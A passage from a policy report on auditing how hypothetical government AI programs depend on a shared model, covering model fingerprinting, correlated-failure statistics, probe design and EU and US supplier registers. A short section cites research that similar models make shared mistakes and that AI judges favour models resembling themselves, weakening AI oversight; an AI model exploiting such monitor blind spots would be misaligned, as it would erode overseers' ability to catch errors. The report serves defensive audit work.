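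*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the millions of models in public repositories are undocumented. If no parent model is listed, that is therefore weak evidence that a model has none. The most popular models are probably better documented than average, so this may be less of a problem for the models that government contractors choose.

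If the developers have published both models' parameters, the auditor can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test of whether two models started training separately. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models, the test correctly identified every pair that had not started separately. This is strong evidence that it can detect adapted copies, because an adapted model starts from its parent's parameters.

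The test wouldn't connect Program C's model to M. M's parameters are secret, so the auditor can't compare them with those of C's model. The two models also started training separately, since C's model learned from M's answers but never contained M's parameters. The base-model entry for C's model could therefore be accurate without mentioning M. The auditor has to check the training data. The developer may have named a dataset whose page lists M as the source of the answers.

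### Identifying a model from its answers

If the records are missing or doubtful, the auditor can question the product itself. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) developed *LLMmap*, a tool that sends a product a few carefully chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models. With as few as eight questions, it distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. They designed it to work even when the product's maker has added hidden instructions or connected the model to a collection of documents.

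Writing style can also identify a model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five well-known chatbots wrote a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Much of the signal remained after another model rewrote or translated the text, so style could help identify M even if a reseller edits its answers before displaying them.

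Both results depend on the right model being among the candidates. A classifier that can only choose among five candidates will pick one even if the text came from a sixth model. The accuracy figures come from models that developers have since replaced, so an auditor would need new samples from current versions.

A different test asks whether two sources of answers are the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect many answers to the same questions from a product and from a reference copy of the model. They then calculate

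D = S(product, product) + S(reference, reference) − 2 × S(product, reference),

where *S* is the average similarity between answers from the two named sources. Suppose answers from the product resemble one another with a score of 0.70, and so do answers from the reference copy. If the similarity between the two sources is also 0.70, *D* is zero, as it should be for the same model. If it is only 0.55, *D* is 0.30. The test then mixes the answers at random many times to see how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

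With about ten answers per question, the test had a median success rate of 77.4% at detecting various changes to a model. In summer 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers measurably different from those of Meta's released versions. A service can therefore run a model that is recognizably related to the original but has changed, for example because the provider compressed it to save money.

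The product might still run a modified M if the test finds a difference, and the auditor may have collected too few answers if it finds none. A small difference together with a match in LLMmap would be reasonable grounds to suspect that the product is built on M and to ask the reseller.

Tests are harder to use on a product that doesn't return text. If Program A reports only "pathogen detected" or "not detected", the auditor has no writing style to analyze and would need access to the model's original answers. She should also get permission, since unusual questions to a live detection system could trigger false alarms or breach the supplier's terms.

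Detecting that one model learned from another is less reliable. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify a model's "teacher", the model it learned from, using its answers. Matching words and phrases was unreliable, but the student models copied their teachers' usual grammatical patterns. The method needs a list of possible teachers, and two similar teachers could leave similar traces. It might support a suspicion about Program C's model, but it wouldn't be enough to confirm it.

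### Adding model M to the dependency record

The auditor applies each method to the three hypothetical programs:

| Method | A: calls M directly | B: calls M through a reseller | C: uses a model trained on M's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and version records | Finds M | Finds only the reseller, unless the reseller shares its records | Finds only the open-weight model |
| Bill of materials | Finds M if the contractor lists outside services | Finds M if the reseller gives its real name | Finds M only if someone has filled in the optional training fields |
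| Public lineage records | No help | No help | May find M through the training data |
| Tests of answers | Can confirm M | Can identify M if the product returns enough text | May suggest M as the teacher |

No single method is likely to find all three uses. Contracts would be enough for A, but an auditor who checked only the contracts would conclude that the programs had three different AI suppliers. For B, the auditor runs the tests, gets a probable match with M, and asks the reseller, which confirms it in writing. For C, the auditor finds a training dataset named on the developer's page, and the dataset's page lists an early version of M as the source of the answers.

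She then records how each program depends on M:

| Hypothetical program | Version of M | Evidence | If M's developer withdraws it | If M's developer releases a new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A fixed, dated version | Contract and usage log | A stops | A changes when the old version retires |
| B | Always the newest | Reseller's written reply and tests | B stops | B changes the same day |
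| C | An early version, used only in training | Dataset's page | C continues | C stays the same |

A bad update could therefore reach A and B at different times, so A's staff could learn from B's trouble if the two agencies talk. But a stricter classifier could reach both on the same day. The auditor gives C's "trained on" arrow a low confidence score because the dataset's page has no information on how much M's answers influenced the finished model.

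## Testing whether different AI models fail on the same cases

To find out whether two programs will make the same mistakes, an auditor has to compare what their systems get wrong. Even a complete list of suppliers and models can't show this. Program C's model has its own developer and parameters, yet it might fail on the same cases as M. So might a model with no link to M in its lineage, because separately built systems can share blind spots, which are kinds of input that they all handle badly. Regulators' diversity attributes don't reveal these blind spots because they compare only how engineers built the systems.

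### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers have faced the same problem. In the late 1970s, some proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that this entry test would not remove the same faults from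 all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 versions on one million new cases and checked the answers against a thoroughly tested 28th program.

The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight versions failed.

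The common faults Knight and Leveson had analyzed all involved versions from both universities, so a shared teacher cannot explain them. One fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this from the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points line up, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Because of this mistake, one version failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another version failed.

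Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment's programs were short, its testing was inadequate and the students who wrote the programs had worked casually. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested whether their versions failed independently.

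A NASA team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, ran 20 versions of a program on 921,000 cases in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It also rejected the hypothesis that the versions fail independently, which is good evidence that the first result was not a fluke. However, students wrote the programs in all these experiments, so the results don't settle how often professionals would make the same mistakes.

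Using extra versions still reduced failures in the experiment. Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate at 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for three versions voting together, which is about 17 times lower. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for three would have been roughly 0.000001.

### How difficulty links separate systems

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that systems can fail together even if their developers have nothing in common except the task, because some inputs are harder than others.

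Define the difficulty of an input, θ, as the share of all the systems that developers might have built for the job that would fail on it. If someone picks two of those systems at random, the chance that both fail on that input is θ × θ. Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the average failure rate of a single system. Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The first term is the joint failure rate we would expect if the systems failed independently. Because a variance can't be negative, the two systems fail together at least that often on average, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

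Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with a difficulty of 0.01, and 10% are hard, with a difficulty of 0.41. A single system's average failure rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05.

The chance that both systems fail is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169.

If the two systems failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be 0.05², or 0.0025. It is actually 0.0169, and the difference of 0.0144 is the variance in failure probability across inputs. The systems therefore fail together nearly seven times as often as they would if they were independent, almost always on the hard inputs.

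Shared failures can greatly reduce the value of backups. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, each version of a program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Five versions voting together fail about 100 times less often than one. If their failures were independent, they would fail more than 100,000 times less often.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) replied that developers can deliberately use different methods, so that each method has its own hard inputs. If the difficulties under the two methods are θ₁ and θ₂, then

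P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the second method also finds 10% of inputs hard, but a different 10%. The chance that both fail becomes

0.1 × 0.41 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.41 + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.0009.

This is about a third of what independence predicts. Littlewood calls such a result "theoretically possible" in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. To achieve it, an agency needs evidence that different inputs are hard for the two methods, and hiring a different contractor doesn't provide that evidence.

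### Measurements of AI models

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues measured shared mistakes by looking only at questions that both models missed. The 60% agreement mentioned at the start came from 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They also studied 349 models on another leaderboard, with 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options. When two of these models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

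In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. An auditor who gets such a result should go back to the developers and ask about the models' lineage.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead correct for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. The correction is

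κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the models match on 91% of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would if they were independent, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, uses this formula but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its first choice.

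"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of hard questions, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, even after allowing for developer and architecture. In their data, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the other. These effects are small compared with the agreement between models from different companies, so switching developers may remove less of the overlap in errors than an agency expects.

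Developers have since replaced most of those models, but the finding holds for some much newer ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better in 400 pairs. The models were right about 92% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means that they are wrong on exactly the same cases. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent models:

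n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

Sharing a developer made little difference in this study. Pairs of leading models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Google's Gemini models had 0.40. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight model was 0.07, but a low correlation does not by itself make the small model a good second opinion.

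But the small models were wrong about 34% of the time, compared with 11% for the leading ones. With these averages, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8% of cases, compared with about 5.3% for two leading models from different developers. A low error correlation can therefore barely reduce joint failures if the second model is much worse. An auditor should report the joint failure rate as well as the correlation.

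Correlations between pairs of models also can't show how often three or more models fail together. Suppose that three models each miss four questions out of 100, and each pair has one missed question in common. The pairwise correlations are the same whether all three models miss the same question or each pair shares a different one, leaving no question that all three miss.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers fail on the same cases. All of them got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3%. The study is a preprint by a single author at a company, and because it found only 17 such problems, the margin of error is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong, so anyone repeating the test should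 check the key for those problems by hand.

Models seem to share errors in forecasting too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while the figure for people is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

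An auditor could mistake error patterns that are side effects of the test for blind spots that models share. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied 24 models and found that the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small model. Within a single model, linked errors appeared only when a whole run of questions used the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

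### Matched probes

The models in these studies all answered the same questions, but no single test would work for all three hypothetical programs. A set of wastewater samples, for example, couldn't be used to test Program C. The auditor could ask the underlying models general-knowledge questions, but the scores might have little to do with how the programs perform.

She can instead use *matched probes*. Each probe is a set of three inputs, one per program, that present the same difficulty in the form each program normally receives. For example, one probe might test whether the programs notice a correction near the end of a long record:

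| Hypothetical program | Input | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| A: wastewater analysis | A report lists a pathogen as absent; a later note says the laboratory found it | Report the pathogen |
| B: intrusion detection | A log marks a connection as approved; a later entry says nobody approved it | Raise an alarm |
| C: forged-message detection | A record lists a message as genuine; a later entry says the agency never sent it | Mark the message as forged |

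Other probes could use an unfamiliar unit of measurement, contradictory dates or a name that came into use after the developers trained the models. People who know each program's work should write the inputs, drawing on real cases where possible. Each input needs a control version without the difficulty. If A misses the pathogen even when the report is short and clear, its failure on the probe isn't evidence that it mishandles corrections.

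The auditor should run the probes through complete copies of the programs, including their filters and instructions, and record the model versions. Each probe should be run several times because a model may answer differently the next time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses five separately sampled answers per question. The auditor should still count five answers to one probe as one probe. Hossain and colleagues found that treating every model's vote as independent, instead of counting each case once, could change a test's conclusion in up to 28% of comparisons.

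She should grade the results against answers she has established in advance rather than use another AI model as the judge, because Goel and colleagues found that such judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own. She should also check simple grading software. The first version of Chen's software misread one verbose model's answers so badly that the model's measured accuracy was off by 26 percentage points.

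### Comparing joint errors with chance

Suppose the auditor runs 400 probes. Before looking at the programs' results, she gives the probes to a separate panel of models unrelated to M and labels as hard the 100 that the panel gets wrong most often. A and B are each wrong on 40 probes, 30 of them hard. C is wrong on 60, 45 of them hard.

The simplest comparison ignores difficulty. A and B are each wrong on 10% of probes, so independence predicts that both will be wrong on 1%, or four probes. To allow for difficulty, the auditor makes the calculation separately for each group and adds the results:

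hard: 30 × 30 / 100 = 9

easy: 10 × 10 / 300 ≈ 0.3.

The full results, all invented, are:

| Hypothetical programs | Wrong together | Expected if all probes are equal | Expected after allowing for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 18 | 4 | 9.3 |
| A and C | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| B and C | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| All three | 7 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

Without the last column, every pair would appear to share a weakness. Once the auditor allows for difficulty, only A and B still fail together more often than expected. She can check whether this is luck by shuffling B's results thousands of times, keeping the hard and easy probes separate. The shuffled results would almost never produce 18 joint errors. This fits with her knowledge that A and B both call M.

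C's errors overlap with those of the other two programs no more than the difficulty of the probes would explain, so the test gives no sign that C's model inherited M's mistakes. The model might still have inherited mistakes on material that the probes don't cover. All three programs failed together seven times, when about four such failures were expected. Chance could easily produce that difference, so it doesn't show a link beyond difficulty.

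Those seven still matter to the government because no program gave the right result, whatever the reason. The unadjusted count measures how exposed the programs are, and the adjusted comparison helps the auditor choose a remedy. Replacing M in Program B might reduce the extra overlap with A, but B's agency would have to pay for and test a second model. The new model might fail just as often on the hard probes. To reduce those failures, the agency would need a method that has difficulty with different cases, such as a fixed rule that looks for later corrections.

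Retesting needs new probes. If all three contractors tune their programs on the same probes, the scores will rise, but that won't necessarily mean the programs can handle other cases. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that testing and fixing separate versions may make each more reliable but leave them less diverse.

### How many probes an auditor needs

Joint failures may be rare, and a small test can easily miss them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, an auditor needs about 3 divided by the true rate:

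| True rate of joint failure | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | About 60 |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

By the same rule, if 400 probes produced no joint failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3/400, or about 0.75%. These numbers hold only if the probes are separate cases. An auditor who makes 300 probes by changing the names in ten examples may have little more information than ten probes would give.

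Estimating a failure rate accurately takes more probes than finding one failure, and for very rare failures it takes more than anyone could run. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. An agency that claims its programs will fail together only once in a million cases therefore can't support the claim with a few thousand probes.

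An auditor can find more joint failures by including extra hard cases, as long as she doesn't report the result as the rate in normal use. In the example, hard cases make up 25% of the probes. Suppose they make up only 5% of real work, and that A and B failed together on 17 hard probes and one easy one. The estimate for real work is

0.05 × 17/100 + 0.95 × 1/300 ≈ 0.012.

That is about 1.2%, compared with 4.5% in the test. The 1.2% depends heavily on the 5% figure, which she would have to estimate from the agencies' records.

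### From probes to real emergencies

Matched probes give all three programs the same difficulty at the same time. In normal use, a confusing correction might reach A in March and C in October, so programs that often err together in the test might very rarely fail together in practice. In a national emergency, laboratories, utilities and emergency managers might all send hurried reports and corrections in the same week, and the test would then be closer to real conditions.

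Staff also affect what happens after a model makes a mistake. A laboratory scientist may notice that A's result contradicts the measurements, while a message may go out before anyone checks C's decision. The auditor can include staff in some of the tests, or search old incident records for cases that the programs missed in the same period. Benchmark results can't replace this work, because they come from testing models without the surrounding program, on tasks such as mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

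An attacker would look for inputs that ordinary test cases don't include, and one attack can sometimes work against several different models. Security testing specialists have to examine that risk separately, so an auditor should not present a low rate of joint errors on ordinary test cases as evidence that the models are safe from attack.

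## Getting dependency data from agencies and suppliers

In the hypothetical example, the auditor needed the reseller's written reply to connect Program B to model M, and B's settings to confirm that its log-ins went through cloud X. Collecting this information is harder than doing the audit's calculations. A computer can find the minimal cut sets for three programs almost instantly, but only from dependencies the auditor knows about.

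Dependency data is hard to collect because nobody has all of it. Each agency knows its own contracts but rarely sees another agency's. A supplier knows who supplies it, but it may have promised to keep those contracts confidential, and it often knows little about companies further down the chain. The auditor may have no legal right to question any of these organizations.

Financial supervisors in the European Union have the same problem with banks and insurers, and they have built the most complete working system for collecting this kind of data.

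### What European financial firms record

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a *register of information* about their contracts for computing, software, data and communications services. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) divides the register into 15 linked tables with almost 100 columns. These are the most useful for an auditor:

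| Subject | What the firm enters |
|---|---|
| Function | Its own name for the activity, whether it is critical, and how many hours it can take to recover |
| Supplier | An identification code, a legal name, and the code of the ultimate parent company |
| Service | One of 19 types, such as data analysis, network infrastructure or three kinds of cloud service |
| Supply chain | Each supplier's position in the chain and the company it supplies |
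| Location | The countries where the supplier provides the service and stores or processes data |
| Reliance | One of four levels, up to immediate and severe interruption if the service fails |
| Substitutes | How hard the supplier is to replace, whether there is an exit plan, and whether the firm has identified an alternative |

The register also distinguishes the company that signs a contract from the one that uses the service. The same distinction would help with Program B, where a central technology office may pay for the log-ins the program uses.

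Each supplier has a *rank*. A company that contracts directly with the financial firm has rank 1, its subcontractor has rank 2, and so on with no upper limit. The firm must list every direct supplier. Below that, it lists only subcontractors that support a critical or important function and whose disruption would impair the security or continuity of the service. (If the direct supplier belongs to the firm's own corporate group, the firm must also list at least the first outside company.)

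This rule excludes companies such as the one that cleans a subcontractor's offices, but the firm itself decides which functions are critical. If it underrates a function, the record may stop at rank 1. The firm also relies on its direct suppliers to identify the subcontractors.

The firm doesn't have to enter a reference number for the contract between a supplier and its subcontractor, so it can show that one company supplies another without obtaining their contract. A government could copy this feature to avoid many disputes about confidentiality.

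### How common codes join the registers

Names are unreliable for matching suppliers because companies have subsidiaries and people spell names differently. DORA registers instead use the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies one company worldwide. A supplier in the EU can use a European company identifier in place of an LEI, but a supplier outside the EU must have an LEI. The Commission tells firms to provide both codes if they are available, so that supervisors can match entries when two firms use different kinds of code for the same supplier.

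Suppose the government in the hypothetical example required its defense programs to keep similar registers. Part of the combined data might look like this:

| Hypothetical program | Rank | Supplier | Company or agency it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | M's developer | A's agency |
| B | 1 | The reseller | B's agency |
| B | 2 | M's developer | The reseller |
| C | 1 | C's contractor | C's agency |

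A search for the standard code that identifies M's developer would find both A and B, even though B's agency has no contract with that developer. This is the upstream comparison from earlier in the report, using standard codes instead of product names.

The search would not find C, because its contractor downloaded an open-weight model and the register covers only contracts for services. The model's developer might never appear in the register, let alone the source of its training data.

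The match between A and B also identifies only a company. If M's developer sold several models, A and B might use different ones. The register has no column for an AI model or its version, and none of its 19 service types is specific to AI. But firms may add their own information, so a supervisor could ask for a model column without redesigning the register.

### How supervisors chose the critical providers

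The three European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets in the EU, used the registers to decide which technology providers to supervise directly. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they first collected data from the registers. Then, with national supervisors, they assessed each provider's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. Finally, the authorities notified the providers they considered critical and gave them a chance to respond.

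The authorities announced the results on November 18, 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 providers. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the data-center companies Equinix and InterXion, telecommunications companies such as Orange and Deutsche Telekom, and the financial data company Bloomberg. The list includes no company whose main business is developing AI models, although several of the cloud providers sell access to models.

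This is good evidence that supervisors can combine thousands of separate records and use the result, but weaker evidence that the registers reveal hidden connections, because most of the names are unsurprising. The criteria also concern each provider's importance, whereas an auditor would use the same data to check whether two particular programs share a provider, however small.

Small or unlisted providers can still cause trouble. A-Team Insight's *DORA CTPP List Published, But Who's Missing?* pointed to disruptive incidents at companies not on the list. Cloudflare, for example, is not listed, although its services went down with Google's cloud in June 2025.

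Legal boundaries are another difficulty because technical dependencies cross them. The DORA list names the European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that supervisors' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A register entry for Amazon's European subsidiary would not have shown the link to Virginia that affected customers in every region in October 2025.

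### Errors in the registers

The authorities held a trial in 2024, before firms had to submit final registers. The consultancy EY reports that firms entered more than 25,000 contracts with roughly 10,000 suppliers. Only 6.5% of the submissions passed all 116 data-quality checks, and about 47% failed more than five.

Most of the registers in the trial were also incomplete. Firms entered more than 18,000 functions and rated 80% of them critical, perhaps because they had collected data on their critical functions first. Later registers will probably have fewer errors, since this was a first attempt.

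Some errors matter much more than others in an audit. A missing contract date would not affect the search for M, but a wrong supplier code could hide the connection between A and B. Automatic checks can find a badly formed code, but they can't detect that the reseller is missing a second row for M's developer. A register could therefore pass every check and still lack the most important dependency.

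Incident reports are one way to look for such omissions. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury says outside suppliers caused nearly a third of them, or roughly 1,100. A supervisor could check whether the supplier that caused each of these incidents was already in the firm's register. If it often wasn't, the registers would be missing dependencies that matter. Pillsbury also says reporting practices differ across the EU, so this comparison would be fairer within a country than between countries.

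### Recent changes in the EU

The authorities have started to consider AI models under DORA, and on July 31, 2026, they issued a statement on managing technology risks from *frontier* models, the most capable ones. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement creates no new legal duties for the models' suppliers. Suppliers should still expect financial firms to question them more closely about security and subcontractors. A bank may therefore ask a reseller which model it uses, but whether the reseller must answer will depend largely on their contract.

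In September 2026, the European Banking Authority also finished guidelines on suppliers of other services, though they have no application date yet. Firms will be able to combine their records of these suppliers with their DORA registers, according to Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026). A combined register for defense programs could list a laboratory's sample courier alongside its cloud provider, so an auditor would not have to search for physical and digital dependencies separately.

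### The UK's approach

The UK also supervises important suppliers directly, under its regime for critical third parties. The Treasury designates the suppliers, and the financial regulators oversee them. Mondaq's *Von Outsourcing zu Infrastruktur* reports that new designations came out on July 13, 2026, and that the two regimes have the same aim but differ in legal structure, philosophy and practice.

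One difference especially relevant to an auditor is that the UK regulators' rules require a designated supplier to map the technology, people and other companies behind its important services. The supplier usually knows these better than its customers do. A UK regulator can ask a designated cloud provider directly what it depends on, whereas an EU bank has to trace its supply chain one company at a time.

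However, a supplier knows less than its customers do about how they use its service. X might not know that B's staff need its log-in service to run software on cloud Y. Also, the UK rules apply only to suppliers the Treasury designates, and the reseller behind Program B is probably too small to qualify. A government looking for shared dependencies would need records from both customers and large suppliers.

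### What US records contain

The US has no register like DORA's for defense programs, but it has several partial sources. The most relevant to AI are the inventories that federal agencies publish each year. An entry describes an AI system's purpose, outputs, and stage of development, and whether the agency bought or built it. Agencies also identify *high-impact* uses, which need extra safeguards because they can affect people's rights or safety.

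The White House's April 2025 policy on these inventories exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and it does not apply to AI in national security systems. The National Security Agency would therefore not have to list its use of Claude Mythos 5. The inventories cover only federal agencies, so an auditor would have to ask cities and utilities separately.

Agencies don't name models consistently, as the search for Claude in the Veterans Affairs and Treasury inventories showed. An auditor can use the inventories to find AI systems worth asking about, but two systems may use the same model even if their entries don't show it.

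Federal risk assessments can't replace dependency data from agencies and suppliers. In December 2024, GAO examined the first assessments of AI risk that federal agencies had prepared for critical infrastructure sectors. All of them identified uses of AI, but none fully measured the level of risk, which would have required estimating both how likely a problem was and how much harm it would do. GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security improve its guidance, and the department agreed. Even better assessments could miss a model that several sectors share, because the agencies prepared them sector by sector.

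RAND researchers tried to fill a related gap from outside. Romanosky, Bordeaux and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Critical IT Products and Services*, looked for the software and companies that matter most to US infrastructure. Their work had four parts:

- They combined data sources to find the most critical software and vulnerabilities on US internet addresses.
- They mapped who owns the most widely used software libraries, the ready-made pieces of code from which developers build applications, and which other libraries these depend on.
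- They identified the technology and communications companies that were most interconnected and could suffer the greatest economic loss.
- They developed a way to connect the national critical functions to the software companies that support them, using market research on who sells each kind of software.

The last part links functions to named companies, which CISA's function map does not do. But it only identifies the companies in a market. If three companies sell intrusion-detection software to utilities, the method can list all three without showing which one Program B uses.

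Romanosky and colleagues also found that small companies with many connections can create disproportionately large risks. Modern applications depend on hundreds of small open-source libraries, each owned and maintained separately. An auditor should therefore look beyond large suppliers. But the loss estimates cover publicly traded companies, so they could omit a private AI developer or a volunteer-run library.

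### What an auditor could join today

| US source | What it can contribute | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's function map | The functions and facilities that a program supports | Most technology suppliers |
| Federal contract records | The direct supplier and its parent company | Most of the supplier's own suppliers |
| AI inventories | Uses of AI, and sometimes the model | Exempt uses, and consistent model names |
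| Romanosky and colleagues' method | Companies that sell each kind of software | The product that a particular program uses |
| Internet measurements | Domain-name and content-delivery companies | Internal services and models |

Federal contract records already identify suppliers by a common code, so an auditor could compare the direct suppliers of many programs fairly quickly. Contractors must also report many of their first-level subcontracts, but this rule excludes general supply agreements that serve several contracts. A reseller would normally buy access to a model through such an agreement.

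By combining all five sources, the auditor could therefore trace a function to a program and usually to the program's direct supplier. She would next need the model and version behind each purchased product, along with the developer's company code. She needs both because a search by company code alone would return too many matches, and a model name alone would be hard to search for.

### A map of shared weaknesses is a target

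An attacker with a complete record of shared dependencies could see where a single attack would do the most damage. In the hypothetical example, the attacker would learn that disabling X would stop all three programs. Attackers can already find some dependencies on the public internet, but this does not justify giving them the rest.

Most of the danger comes from combining the records, since together they show how to attack every program at once, while B's record shows only how to attack B. European supervisors publish the names of the critical providers but not the registers. A US audit could be stricter by having each agency keep its full record and send a small audit team only the supplier and model codes. Few people would then need to see the matches. The team should also keep an offline copy of the map, since a map stored on X would be unavailable during an outage at X.

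Agencies that will not share even the codes could use the encrypted comparison described earlier for cloud providers. Standard codes would keep it from missing near-matches such as "Model M" and "M, version 2". An agency could still add guesses to its own list and see whether the number of matches rose, so someone has to limit how often the comparison runs and how many entries each agency can submit.

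These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it. A government might reasonably decide to audit a few critical programs instead of building a national map. An intruder would learn less from those audits, but the audits would miss dependencies that the programs share with programs and services outside the audit.

### Companies fear disclosure and liability

A supplier may worry that competitors will learn whom it buys from, or that a customer will use an admitted weakness in a lawsuit. In the US, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 already offers some protection for information about infrastructure security that companies voluntarily submit to the Department of Homeland Security, through a program run by CISA. If the information qualifies, the government can't release it under freedom-of-information laws. If the company also submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it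 directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent.

This protection suits a one-time audit better than a permanent register. It covers only voluntary submissions, so Congress might need to extend it to records the department requires. It also doesn't protect the same facts when someone learns them another way. For example, a customer whose own tests show that a product uses M can say so in court.

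Even with legal protection, the reseller may give a vague answer because it could lose the contract. If the audit finds M behind both A and B, the government may want to replace M in one of them. Agencies have the most influence before they sign a contract, when they can require a supplier to name the model behind its product and report any replacement. A large developer might refuse these terms from a small agency, which is a reason for agencies to use the same clause.

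CISA set up advisory councils in mid-2026 that might help agencies and companies agree on a clause and a standard form. They would be a poor place to exchange the records themselves if competitors sit on the same council. Companies will also want to know how confidential the discussions are. The previous body, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which the Department of Homeland Security ended in March 2025, was exempt from federal open-meeting rules. Without a similar exemption, companies are likely to discuss little beyond general policy.

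### Records go out of date

Suppose Program B's record lists ten dependencies, and each one changes on average once every five years. (These are invented figures.) If the agency updates the record once a year, a change goes unrecorded for six months on average. The expected number of wrong entries at a typical moment is

10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.

Now suppose the agency has to report each change within 14 days. Even if it always waits until the last day, the expected number of wrong entries falls to

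10 × 0.2 × 14/365 ≈ 0.08.

Reporting changes as they happen keeps the record far more accurate than a yearly update. An agency can report only the changes it learns about, so the reseller's contract needs a similar deadline for telling the agency about them. A yearly check is still useful for finding changes that nobody reported.

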